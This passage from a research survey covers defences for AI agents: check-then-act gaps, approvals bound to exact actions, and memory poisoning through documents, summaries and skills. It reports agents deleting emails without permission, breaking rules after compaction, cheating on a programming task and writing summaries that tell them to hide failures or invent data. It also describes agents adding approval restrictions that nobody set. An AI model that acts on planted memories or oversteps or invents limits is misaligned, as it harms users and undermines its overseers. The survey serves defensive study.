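Commercial products have had this problem too. Claude Code could run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the project, a flaw that has since been fixed (Rashidi, 2026, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*). Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and traced several of the problems they describe to software that checks an authorization once and then relies on it indefinitely.

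### How many tasks leave a gap

Lilienthal and Hong examined the 66 ordinary tasks in *AgentDojo* that need at least two tool calls. They counted a task as vulnerable if an early call in the reference solution read something that a later call assumed was unchanged, and 56 of the 66 tasks met this definition. They labelled the tasks by hand and did not attack the agent, so the figure does not measure how many tasks an attacker could exploit.

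They then tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to only 53, probably because the requests were already so explicit that the agent had little freedom to plan differently.

The second defence tried to detect vulnerable sequences automatically. GPT-4o read every tool's description and labelled the pairs that could form a risky check and use. A monitor then watched for those pairs during the run. This defence detected 25% of the vulnerable reference solutions and 14% of the vulnerable plans the agent wrote. A tool's description doesn't show whether the second call in a particular task depends on the first.

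The third defence combined a risky pair of tools into one, so the model no longer had to generate anything between the two calls. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to about five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, and Lilienthal and Hong do not explain the difference. They may have counted only the runs their detector flagged, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, both figures omit most of the vulnerable runs.

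### Why a shorter gap is not a closed one

A shorter gap does reduce accidents. Suppose colleagues edit the contact list ten times in an eight-hour day, at random moments. The chance that an edit falls within a given 1.70-second gap is about 0.06%, compared with about 0.002% for a 0.07-second gap.

An attacker who controls a web page or a shared file can choose when it changes, and can try again with the next request. The fused tool still makes two calls, one after the other, so a change can happen between them.

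Fusing also gives the model no chance to think about the first result. This is fine for "look up the accountant's address and send the invoice there", but not for "read the invoice and decide whether to pay it".

### Web pages that change before the agent clicks

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser, using nine test cases they built and five real websites. In each case, the page could change after the agent examined it but before the agent acted.

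| What changes | Example | Which agents resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link that the agent is about to click | Often those that select page elements by reference, but not those that click screen positions |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit decides to buy it | None reliably |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | None reliably |

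All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change. Selecting an element by reference helps when the layout changes, because the reference still leads to the intended link, or to nothing if the link is gone. It doesn't help when the price beside a "Buy" button rises and the button stays where it was.

The attacker in this study controls a web page but gives the agent no instructions, so an entry check for injections would not detect the attack. A page can also change without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement that loads late can cover the spot where the agent is about to click.

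Jiang and colleagues propose monitoring the page while the model plans. The software records changes to the page's structure, text and layout, and checks this record just before the agent acts. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap between checking the page and acting on it from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

A page that updates constantly would presumably cause many cancellations. The monitor also cannot detect a change that has not reached the browser yet, such as another customer buying the last ticket. Only the ticket seller's server can reliably check for such a change, when the order arrives.

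### Four remedies for the email assistant

| Remedy | How the assistant would use it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One atomic operation | A single tool looks up the address and sends the email while the contact list refuses edits | Few tools can control both the list and the mail server |
| Fresh check at the moment of use | The sending tool looks up the address again and stops if it is different | An edit can arrive between this check and the sending |
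| Version number that must still match | Every edit gives the contact entry a new number, and the tool stops if the number has changed | The same, unless one operation compares the number and acts |
| Approval tied to the exact action | The software stores the approved email and sends that copy | The approved address may no longer be right |

An atomic operation is the strongest remedy where available. For example, a calendar server can check that an hour is still free and book it in a single step. This is harder for email because the contact list and the mail server are usually separate systems.

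Version numbers work best when the system that holds the record makes the comparison itself. The assistant could send the contact list a request to change an entry only if the entry is still at version 14, and the list would compare and update in one step. Checking the version number also detects an edit that someone later reversed, which rereading the address would miss.

The last two remedies work well together:

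```
contact  = look_up("accountant")           # address and version number
email    = store_copy(to=contact.address, text=draft, file=invoice)
approval = ask_user(email)                 # may take an hour

if look_up("accountant").version != contact.version:
    stop("The contact entry has changed. Please approve again.")
send(email, approval)                      # sends the stored copy, once
```

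The stored copy must include the invoice's contents, because if it only links to a file on a shared drive, the attachment could still change. The copy must also be kept where the agent cannot edit it. A small gap remains before the last line, but an edit in that gap cannot redirect the invoice. At worst, the email goes to the address the user saw and approved.

### Approvals that cover the whole action

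European rules for online payments already require something similar. The code that a customer uses to confirm a payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and a change to either makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply this idea to agents, in a system that works as follows:

1. The agent sends its proposed tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent cannot control.
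2. The gateway writes the call in a standard form and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes.
3. The gateway builds an approval card from the call itself and lists every recipient. The agent's own explanation appears in a separate box with a warning that it may be false.
4. The user approves on a phone, which signs the digest.
5. The gateway runs its stored copy of the call, once. If the agent comes back with different inputs, the gateway refuses.

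In scripted tests, attempts to change the action after approval always succeeded when the approval covered only the session and never succeeded when it covered the exact call, as expected from the design. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent frameworks and could measure whether the action could change after approval for eight approval mechanisms. Three, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, ran only what the user had approved. One gave partial protection, and the other four allowed the action to change. Developers should therefore confirm that their framework refuses a call that differs from the approved one.

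The card matters as much as the digest, because binding an approval to an action helps little if the user misunderstands the action. In one test, the agent added a blind copy to an outside address and did not mention it in its description. All fifteen language models acting as approvers approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the gateway's card. Across 23 harmful requests, the card raised the refusal rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, that rate would have been about 2%.

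The approver in these tests was simulated, and the results depend heavily on what the approver reads. When the approver compared the card with the user's task, attacks with a false explanation succeeded 54% of the time if the agent had written the card and 3% if it hadn't. When the approver believed the agent's explanation, 54% succeeded with either card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%, which seems a good reason to leave it out. Real users could do much worse than the careful approver in these tests, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they received.

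Even with limits on how often the agent could ask, repeated requests eventually led a simulated person to approve a harmful request in 45% to 60% of trials. Using a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. However, the tests never tampered with that computer's display, which is the situation where a phone should help.

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a similar defence for browser agents. Their software reads the recipient and amount from the web form, not from the label on the button, and shows them in a part of the browser that the page cannot alter. When the browser submits the form, the software compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones and cancels the submission if they differ.

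The test covered 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no approval step, 72% with an ordinary approval based on the button's label, and 0% with the card. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% with no approval step.

The approver was again simulated and refused every action the card flagged as high risk. The zero therefore shows that the card exposed the attacks in this set, but not that people would have stopped them. An email assistant would also need to compare the text of a message and its attachments, which Irshad and colleagues do not do.

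### Files that an approval leaves out

An approval can identify a file exactly but not cover something the file depends on. Suppose the user approves a skill file called "monthly invoices" that reads its recipients from a second file. Anyone who can edit the second file can redirect the invoices without changing the approved file.

In software projects, people approve a file of instructions for publishing or deploying a program, but the run also reads other files. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) examined the history of 20 public projects and found 542 changes to files that an approved run would read. In 296 of them (55%), the approved file itself did not change. These were ordinary edits by developers, so a check on the approved file alone would regularly accept a run that nobody had reviewed in its current form.

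Hossen's solution is to compute one digest over every file the run reads. If any of them changes, the digest no longer matches and the run needs approval again. In these projects, a standing approval would have needed renewal after about one change in ten. The simpler alternative is to approve a snapshot of the whole project and run exactly that, but then even an unrelated edit ends the approval.

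The difficult part is knowing which files to include. Hossen asked two coding agents to produce 62 such records, and 59 covered every relevant file in the agent's workspace. But two records for a cloud deployment included none of the 42 files that define what the deployment creates, and nothing in those records revealed the omission. In 16 runs of that task, the two agents chose five different sets of files. Hossen therefore recommends that the software compute the digest itself and check the agent's list of files independently, for example against the inputs that the deployment tool reports.

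These figures come from project histories and the agents' records, so they don't depend on a simulated approver. For the monthly invoices, the assistant could likewise store the recipient list with the approved skill.

### Deciding which calls may run

Binding ensures that the approved action is the one that runs, but the system still needs a way to decide which actions to approve. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check each proposed tool call before it runs. The model uses the user's request and the history to assess whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an injected instruction, and whether the call is safe.

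When the model flags a tool call, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else, so the task can continue. This reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average, and agents under injection attacks completed about 10% more of their ordinary tasks. The revised call needs its own check because the earlier verdict applied to a different action.

Accuracy varies widely between models in this position. On recorded *AgentDojo* runs, the model that Mou and colleagues trained detected 89% of unsafe calls and classified 92% of all calls correctly. GPT-4o detected every unsafe call but classified only 56% of all calls correctly, because it also flagged many safe ones. Qwen3Guard, a model built to screen text, detected fewer than 2% of the unsafe calls.

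A fixed rule is more dependable when a designer can state the condition exactly. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a simulated bank's customer service agent, which must verify a customer's identity before changing any records. If the agent proposed a change before verifying the customer, the software held back the call and told the agent to do the verification first.

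The study compared an agent that had this rule with one without it, and with a design that split the conversation into phases, such as verification and execution, and offered only the current phase's tools.

| Design | Tasks with a write before verification | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Tools restricted by phase | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
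| Rule on every write | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

When the rule applied to every write, none of the 467 write calls ran before verification. The number of completed tasks rose slightly, but this could be due to chance. The rule also more than doubled the cost because some runs became longer.

The phase design failed because the software had to infer which phase the conversation was in. When it inferred the wrong phase, an early write could still go through. The agent also completed far fewer tasks under this design, because the software often withheld tools the agent needed and caused it to retry.

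The test used one run per task and one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and the 4.3% represents only four tasks. But the zero result does not depend much on the sample, because the code blocks every early write as long as its list of write tools is complete and the agent cannot change the records another way. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote too early in 41.7% of tasks without a rule, so it would probably have benefited more, but Lim and colleagues did not test the rule on it.

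The email assistant could have a similar rule that no change to a payment address takes effect until the user has confirmed it outside the agent. A designer could also forbid the agent from sending anything after it has read untrusted content. Either rule belongs in the tool that performs the action, so that it applies whatever the agent was doing beforehand. Any verification a rule relies on should also expire. If a customer verifies their identity on Monday and someone resumes the conversation a week later, the tool should require verification again.

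### When nothing has changed and the action is still wrong

In the classic file-system failure, the check gives the right answer and then something changes. An agent can also fail when nothing changes, by misreading a page or relying on a statement that was already false when the agent first checked it.

All four remedies can work and the invoice will still go to the stranger if the shared contact list already contains the stranger's address under the accountant's name. The address is the same at every lookup, and the version number matches. The user recognizes the name and approves the email, and the gateway sends exactly that email.

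Such mistakes seem to be common. In the banking tests, DeepSeek-v4-Pro supplied the right inputs for only 72% of its writes, even though the software had put the necessary documents in its prompt. The benchmark is not designed to change records between a read and a write, so most of these errors were presumably misreadings or bad choices. The rule on writes stopped early writes, but the agent still failed about half of its tasks. The benchmark's creators had earlier attributed about 4% of failures to agents that accepted a user's claim without looking it up.

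A fresh check helps with this problem only if it uses a different source. Checking the same contact list again repeats the error, whereas the firm's accounts system might have the right address. The same applies to a stored fact that has gone out of date.

The approval card can also show where a value came from. Irshad and colleagues built a card that shows whether a recipient came from the user's request or from the web page. The email assistant's card could similarly show that the accountant's address came from an email that arrived yesterday, but only if the software recorded the source when it saved the address.

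## Checking what is written to memory

A write check is the natural place to record where a stored fact, such as an address, came from. The software holds each proposed record, checks it against the available information about its origin, and then saves, corrects or rejects it.

The check has to cover every route into memory. The four routes that Dash and colleagues identified need it in different places:

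| Route | What starts the write | What determines the wording | Where the check goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text such as "remember that..." | The text itself | On the memory tool call |
| Standing rule in the system prompt | Anything the model considers worth keeping | The model | On the memory tool call, with the source text attached |
| Compaction | A full context or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model | In the software, between the summary and the store |
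| Finished task turned into a skill | A new kind of task, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user | The model | Before the software saves the skill file, and before each revision |

An attacker can influence when compaction happens by sending an email long enough to fill the context. The agent then writes its summary while the hostile claim is still in the context.

Skill files need repeated checks because Hermes revises its skills after using them. Hermes treats every step that ran without an error as valid, so later steps can depend on a malicious one. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared attacks that persist in session context, memory and reusable skills, and found skills the most vulnerable overall.

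### How often agents save hostile text

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attacks in files, web pages, emails and other material that an agent reads during ordinary tasks. They tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task they searched the agent's memory for the attacker's message or a paraphrase of it. They then made a related request in a new session to see whether the agent acted on the saved text.

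| Attack | Saved by OpenClaw | Used once saved | Saved by Hermes | Used once saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Order that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact with no order | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
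| Invented record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Hostile step in a task that becomes a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The average attack success rate across the two agents was 50.46%, but an attack counted as successful even if the agent only saved the text. For each attack, multiplying the rate of saving the text by the rate of acting on it once saved gives the chance that the agent does both. That chance averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

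The stranger's claim about invoices is a false fact that contains no instruction, and the two agents differ most on this type of attack. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes having looser rules about what to save and loading its memory into every session. Tightening those rules is probably the easiest protection to add, although the agent would also remember less of what its user wants.

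The tests used only one model. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers placed the hostile text directly in the prompt and labelled it as untrusted. An agent that fetches an email itself may get no such label, so it could save more of the hostile text to memory.

### Why injection detectors miss false facts

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection defences against these attacks. In the table below, attacks with obvious signs are those that use orders or repetition, and the others read like ordinary information.

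| Defence | Detected, with obvious signs | Detected, without obvious signs | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

One memory-poisoning attack is a document saying that re-entering a password at a certain website is standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi. Nothing in the wording distinguishes it from a real notice. Retraining the prompt-injection detector PIGuard on memory poisoning raised its detection of such attacks to 46.7%. However, it still missed about half of each kind of attack and flagged 5.3% of harmless text.

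A write check has access to both the proposed record and its source, so it can verify whether the user ever expressed the preference in the record. Dash and colleagues recommend checking at this point and tracking where each record came from, but they did not test such a check.

### Records that do harm only later

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, did test write checks. Their benchmark, MemPoison-Bench, has 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty:

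- One harmful record, such as a false statement that a company's production system has moved to the attacker's web address.
- Several fragments that look harmless separately. One mentions a new environment for deploying software, another praises its speed, and a third gives its address, which belongs to the attacker.
- A record that matters only in a certain situation, such as an instruction to copy the attacker on the monthly financial report.

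The study tested each case with and without the poison on ten models and three kinds of memory. A case counted as corrupted if the agent's later answer matched what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | One harmful record | Fragments | Record with a trigger | Ordinary tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
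| Language model that judges each record before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that any write check must either admit fragments that look harmless or block so much ordinary information that memory stops being useful.

Their results support a weaker claim. The consistency check missed more of the delayed attacks, but it still prevented 56% of the corruption from fragments and 64% from triggers, compared with 89% from single records. The language-model judge prevented about 75% of the corruption from triggers and 73% from single records. If delay alone hid the harm, the judge should have done clearly worse on triggers than on single records.

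The instruction about the financial report takes effect at the end of the month, but it already contains the attacker's address when the agent saves it. The third fragment also contains a suspicious address. A write check on who supplied each address could therefore stop both, even if it cannot predict how the agent will use them.

The attack in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) is harder to detect. The attacker gives the agent a series of harmless tasks, and each lesson the agent saves must also be harmless by itself, but together the lessons weaken the agent's safety. A check that examines one record at a time has nothing to reject. To detect the attack, a check would have to compare each new record with those already in memory.

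Attacks that get through can still do a lot of damage. Averaged over several write-time defences, 83.6% of fragment attacks caused corruption once the agent retrieved all the fragments together. The small loss on ordinary tasks may also be misleading, because Gao and colleagues measured it without any poisoned records. It doesn't show how often the checks would reject a genuine record that resembles an attack, such as a supplier's new bank details.

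### Attacks on assistants that people use

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested the models behind several commercial assistants, imitating each provider's memory tools where they could. The attacker controlled a document that the user asked the assistant to read. The document contained text designed to make the assistant save a false fact about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. One language model wrote this text, and another explained why unsuccessful versions had failed.

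When the false fact concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, GPT-5.5 saved it 99.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64.2%. When the false fact was meant to change an agent's actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. The researchers then tried some of the successful attacks on the public web interfaces, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases and Kimi in 22. Because these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, the counts show that the weakness exists in real products but not how often a new attack would succeed.

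In later sessions, a separate model that selected memories retrieved the false one for at least 90% of related requests and at most 18% of unrelated ones. When the false memory was in the context for a related agent task, the models acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. A user might therefore notice nothing until the subject comes up again, which could be weeks later.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried telling the models not to save anything in response to a request in a document. An automatically optimized version of this instruction reduced the rate for preferences and beliefs on Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attacker who adapted to it raised the rate to 64.6%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same instruction held the rate at zero even against the adapted attack. A write check outside the model would depend less on which model the developer chose.

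Companies already use memory poisoning for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons containing hidden prompts meant to plant lasting commands in an assistant's memory. Search Engine Journal, in *Microsoft: 'Summarize With AI' Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations*, reports more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how many assistants saved the commands.

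The instructions are in the button's link, and a link can fill in the message that the user sends to the assistant. A write check that accepts anything in the user's message could let the assistant save the advertisement as the user's own preference. The software should treat text from a link as untrusted until the user confirms it.

### What compaction can get wrong

A summary can introduce three kinds of error, and a check needs different information to detect each one:

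| Before compaction | In the summary | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email gives a new address for invoices | "User wants invoices sent to the new address" | The source of each claim |
| The user asks for deletion suggestions and forbids deleting anything yet | "Task: delete old newsletters" | A separate list of standing rules |
| The user approves the deletion of one newsletter | "User has approved deletions" | A log of approvals |

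MPBench's repeated claims exploit the first error, because models that write summaries tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance. A check before the summary is saved could trace each claim to its source and drop any that came only from a stranger.

Summer Yue blamed her deleted emails on the loss of a rule. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that the rule had worked well on her small test inbox. She had also removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, though she may have missed some.

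*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident with GPT-OSS-120B. The agent had to suggest deletions and wait for approval, and the software compacted the context at 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the compaction summary had left out the approval rule.

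Estimates of how often summaries lose rules vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long histories, mostly at the beginning, and found that 17% survived on average. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' instructions survived the next compaction. The 81% figure is probably closer to what users of current coding agents experience, since Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and built many of their histories from unrelated conversations.

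Even in the real sessions, summaries were most likely to lose the rules that matter most for safety. They lost 36.8% of instructions about what the agent should leave alone, compared with 6.2% of those about what to build. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover the goal of its work from files on disk, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

Losses also build up, because each new summary starts from the previous one. Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, although the compaction prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. The lost rules do not explain the cheating, though, because it began before the first compaction.

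### Keeping rules outside the summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents do after a rule disappears from their context. Seven models received rules such as "never email anyone outside the company", and later a request that would break the rule. None broke it while the full history was in the context. After the history was compacted into a summary, they broke it 30% of the time on average. The summaries were very short, which makes losing a rule more likely. In a separate test, violations fell from 28% to 7% when the summary limit was raised from 15 words to 300.

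The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A developer who uses a cheap model for compaction should therefore test its summaries, even if the agent follows rules well.

An attacker can also cause a summary to lose policy notes. In Chen's tests, text from an untrusted source included an instruction to leave out these notes to save space. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had completely resisted a simpler version of this request, but this version led to violations in 65% of cases. A write check that looks only for harmful additions would miss this attack, because it removes policy notes.

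Chen's remedy is to keep the rules in a separate store and put them back word for word after every compaction. This stopped all violations in the main tests and added about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents still completed 99% of permitted requests. Chen also found no loss when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, so developers should put their own rules there if they can.

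Users rarely label their constraints, so the software has to find them first. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that collects these constraints and adds them to the summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived in each of their three main settings.

Restoring the rule may not be enough if the rest of the summary is wrong. In the inbox experiment, repeating the rule after compaction reduced the share of sessions with unauthorized deletions only from 30% to 13%. In one summary, the request for suggestions had become a task to delete emails, which left the agent with conflicting instructions. The write check should also compare the task in the summary with the user's original request, and deletions still need an action check.

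The separate store needs protection too. When Chen added a fake operator message claiming to replace the stored rules, agents broke those rules in 17% of cases. A label saying that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced this only to 10%. Changes to the rules should come through a channel that cannot be faked by text in the model's context, such as a settings page.

### Permissions that nobody gave

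A summary can also record a permission the agent does not have. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared summaries by small open models with a record of what the agent was allowed to do. In one set of tests, at least 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's summaries and 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's contained a false permission. In one case, a colleague approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval.

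To see whether these sentences mattered, Chu replaced them with neutral text and reran the agents from the same point. Unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu decided to pool these runs only after seeing the main results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Agents that received the full history took no unauthorized actions.

Chu also describes reports from OpenAI that some of the summaries its models wrote during training contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says that better grading lowered the rate in later runs. People often don't read these summaries, so an automatic check may be the only chance to find such instructions.

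A check can catch false permissions by comparing each permission being written to memory with the software's own log of approvals and withdrawals. The log should record exactly what the user approved, because some of the models in Chu's study treated permission to delete one record as permission to delete others.

### Mistakes saved as experience

Suppose the email assistant cannot reach the company's accounts system, so it takes a supplier's bank details from the latest email. The payment goes through, and the assistant saves these steps as its procedure for paying invoices. Nobody has attacked it, and the details may have been correct. But it will now skip the accounts system every time, even when the latest email is from the stranger.

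*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tests whether ordinary experience makes agents less safe. The agents first save lessons from web and household tasks, with the underlying model unchanged, and then go through safety tests. Developers could run the same kind of test before they let an agent write its own skills. Checks on new skills should also verify that the agent was allowed to take each step, because an agent can finish a task by taking a shortcut that breaks a rule.

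Agents can also draw the wrong conclusion from a refusal. In some of Chu's tests, the system refused an agent's request to publish to the wrong place. The agent then wrote in its summary that publishing needed approval, although publishing to the right place did not. Removing the false sentence only reduced the number of runs in which agents asked for approval from 197 to 190 out of 236. Replacing it with the true permission, including the right place to publish, reduced the number to 48. So a write check may need to correct a mistaken record rather than reject it, since rejecting it can leave the agent without a fact it needs.

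Chu also reduced false restrictions before they reached the summary. The system prompt had said, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced this vague sentence with one saying that only the rules or the user's request could require approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

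Conversation with the user can also reinforce an error. Lin and colleagues describe agents that repeat or assume personal details about a user. The user's reply then strengthens the stored profile. A write check should not treat a user's failure to object as confirmation.

### One user's records in another user's session

If a whole office uses the email assistant, a true record can cause harm when the assistant applies it to the wrong person. Ana tells the assistant to send her invoices to a new accountant, and it saves "Invoices go to the new accountant." It then sends Ben's invoices to that accountant too.

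Lin and colleagues discuss experiments with invented users in which a shared memory returned one user's entries to another. The researchers could block this by giving each user a separate section of the store, by filtering records by owner, or by checking the owner after retrieval. The last two depend on the write check because they work only if the software saved the owner with each record. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies how recording the owner affects the misuse of one person's account on behalf of another.

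*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding outside content from the main model until someone confirms the exact text. Some knowledge, such as how to submit an expense claim, is worth sharing, so a shared record becomes available to everyone without further checks once enough users or their agents have confirmed it. If someone rejects the record, the software stops promoting it and a panel of later users decides whether to keep it.

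In tests with communities of up to 90 agents, none of the direct injections the researchers tried became available this way. But a confirmation records only that someone approved the text, not that it is true. If Ana's colleagues all confirmed the sentence about the new accountant because it was true for them, the assistant would still send Ben's invoices to the wrong place. To prevent this, the record would have to name the people it applies to before anyone confirmed it.

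## Checking what is read back from memory

A record can be correct when the assistant saves it but wrong by the time it is used. Suppose the user says in March that invoices go to Dana, the firm's accountant, and in June that Dana has left. A write check in March would have had no reason to reject the record about Dana. A read check runs after the memory system finds a record and before the software adds it to the context, so it can still keep the March record out.

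The read check has information that the write check lacked. It has the current request, so it can detect that a record about Ana's invoices does not apply to Ben's. It also has the other records retrieved for that request, so it can look for contradictions, and those records may include all the harmless-looking fragments that Gao and colleagues used to hide an attack. It can also look up whether anyone has withdrawn the record. But it usually lacks the conversation that produced the record, and it lacks the source unless the software saved it. The stranger's claim comes back as "User wants invoices forwarded to this address", without the email it came from.

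The agent may also load the record into a more trusted place, such as the model's instructions in Hermes or the developer's prompt in OpenAI's sandbox agents. Developers train models to give such text priority over tool results, so a model can give a stranger's sentence more weight when it comes back from memory than when it first appeared in the email.

### Revoked records that still come back

When a new fact contradicts an old one, many memory systems mark the old fact invalid but keep it so that people can audit the history. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether this mark stops the old fact from reaching the agent.

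Researchers loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy that allowed something harmful and a current policy that forbade it. One revoked policy let staff send personal data to outside vendors. The researchers then asked an ordinary question, and an agent chose between a safe and an unsafe action using what the memory system returned. They used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each combination. In some tests they stored the old policy as already revoked, while in others they supplied ordinary text about the change and the system had to detect it.

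| System | Old policy stored as revoked | Change described in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned it | Marked it revoked in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0 | Withheld it by default, but returned it after a change to one setting | Never marked it |
| langmem and cognee | Deleted it | Never marked it |
| Zep | Not possible through its API | Marked it in 6 of 9 scenarios, but hid the mark from the application |

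Graphiti and the altered mem0 returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. Shen and colleagues suggest that similarity search favoured the old policies because their wording was more absolute. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). They never took it when mem0 ran on the same data with its default setting.

Rates ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the flagship models did no better as a group. This makes sense, because the context contained two contradictory policies and no indication of which was current. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when the system prompt had no rule against it and 12.9% when it did. But the two sets of trials used different scenarios, so the gap does not measure the effect of the rule.

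| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Prompt telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter on the chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that retrieves only records not marked revoked | 0 of 1,620 trials |

The prompt did little because the model could not tell which facts were superseded. The retrieval filter removed the old policy before the agent read it, so a result of zero is unsurprising. The filter works only if the memory system has marked the record as superseded and lets the application read the mark. The first table shows that memory systems often do not meet these conditions.

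### Why other checks let revoked records through

A provenance check verifies where a record came from. The revoked policies would pass, because they came from the organization through an authorized channel and a cryptographic signature on them would still be valid. The March record about Dana would also pass, because the user did say it. The agent therefore needs a separate check on whether a record still applies.

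The output filter failed even though the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies, which it would not have in practice. They do not analyse its mistakes, but it probably failed partly because it had to judge whether an action conflicted with the current policy, while the retrieval filter only had to read a label. The output filter's effect varied by model, with unsafe actions falling from 41.1% to 5.6% with Kimi-K2.6 but only from 38.9% to 34.4% with Gemma-3-27B.

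Shen and colleagues also gave agents simulated tools, including a shell and a way to send data out. With no defence, agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of 360 runs. The retrieval filter reduced this to 2.2%, but a guardrail that blocked dangerous shell commands did not change the rate. The guardrail refused a command in only nine runs, because its rules did not cover most of the actions that the old policy encouraged. An action check with better rules could block more, but it would still need access to the current policy.

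### When the agent saves its own conclusion

A filter on revoked records also misses anything the agent concluded from them. If the agent sends an invoice to Dana in July and saves "Sent the July invoice to Dana, as usual", that new record isn't marked as revoked.

In a further test on Graphiti, agents acted on a revoked policy and saved their decisions. New agents then worked on related tasks with the retrieval filter on. They took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs when the researchers wrote the decisions straight into memory, and in 8% to 13% when the decisions went through Graphiti's normal process, which discarded most of them. A designer should therefore turn on the filter before the agent begins saving its own decisions.

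Having a second agent review the first does not solve this if both use the same memory. A reviewer that received its own question and never saw the first agent's proposal still chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of the runs where the first agent had. When the filter checked what every agent read from memory, none of them took the unsafe action.

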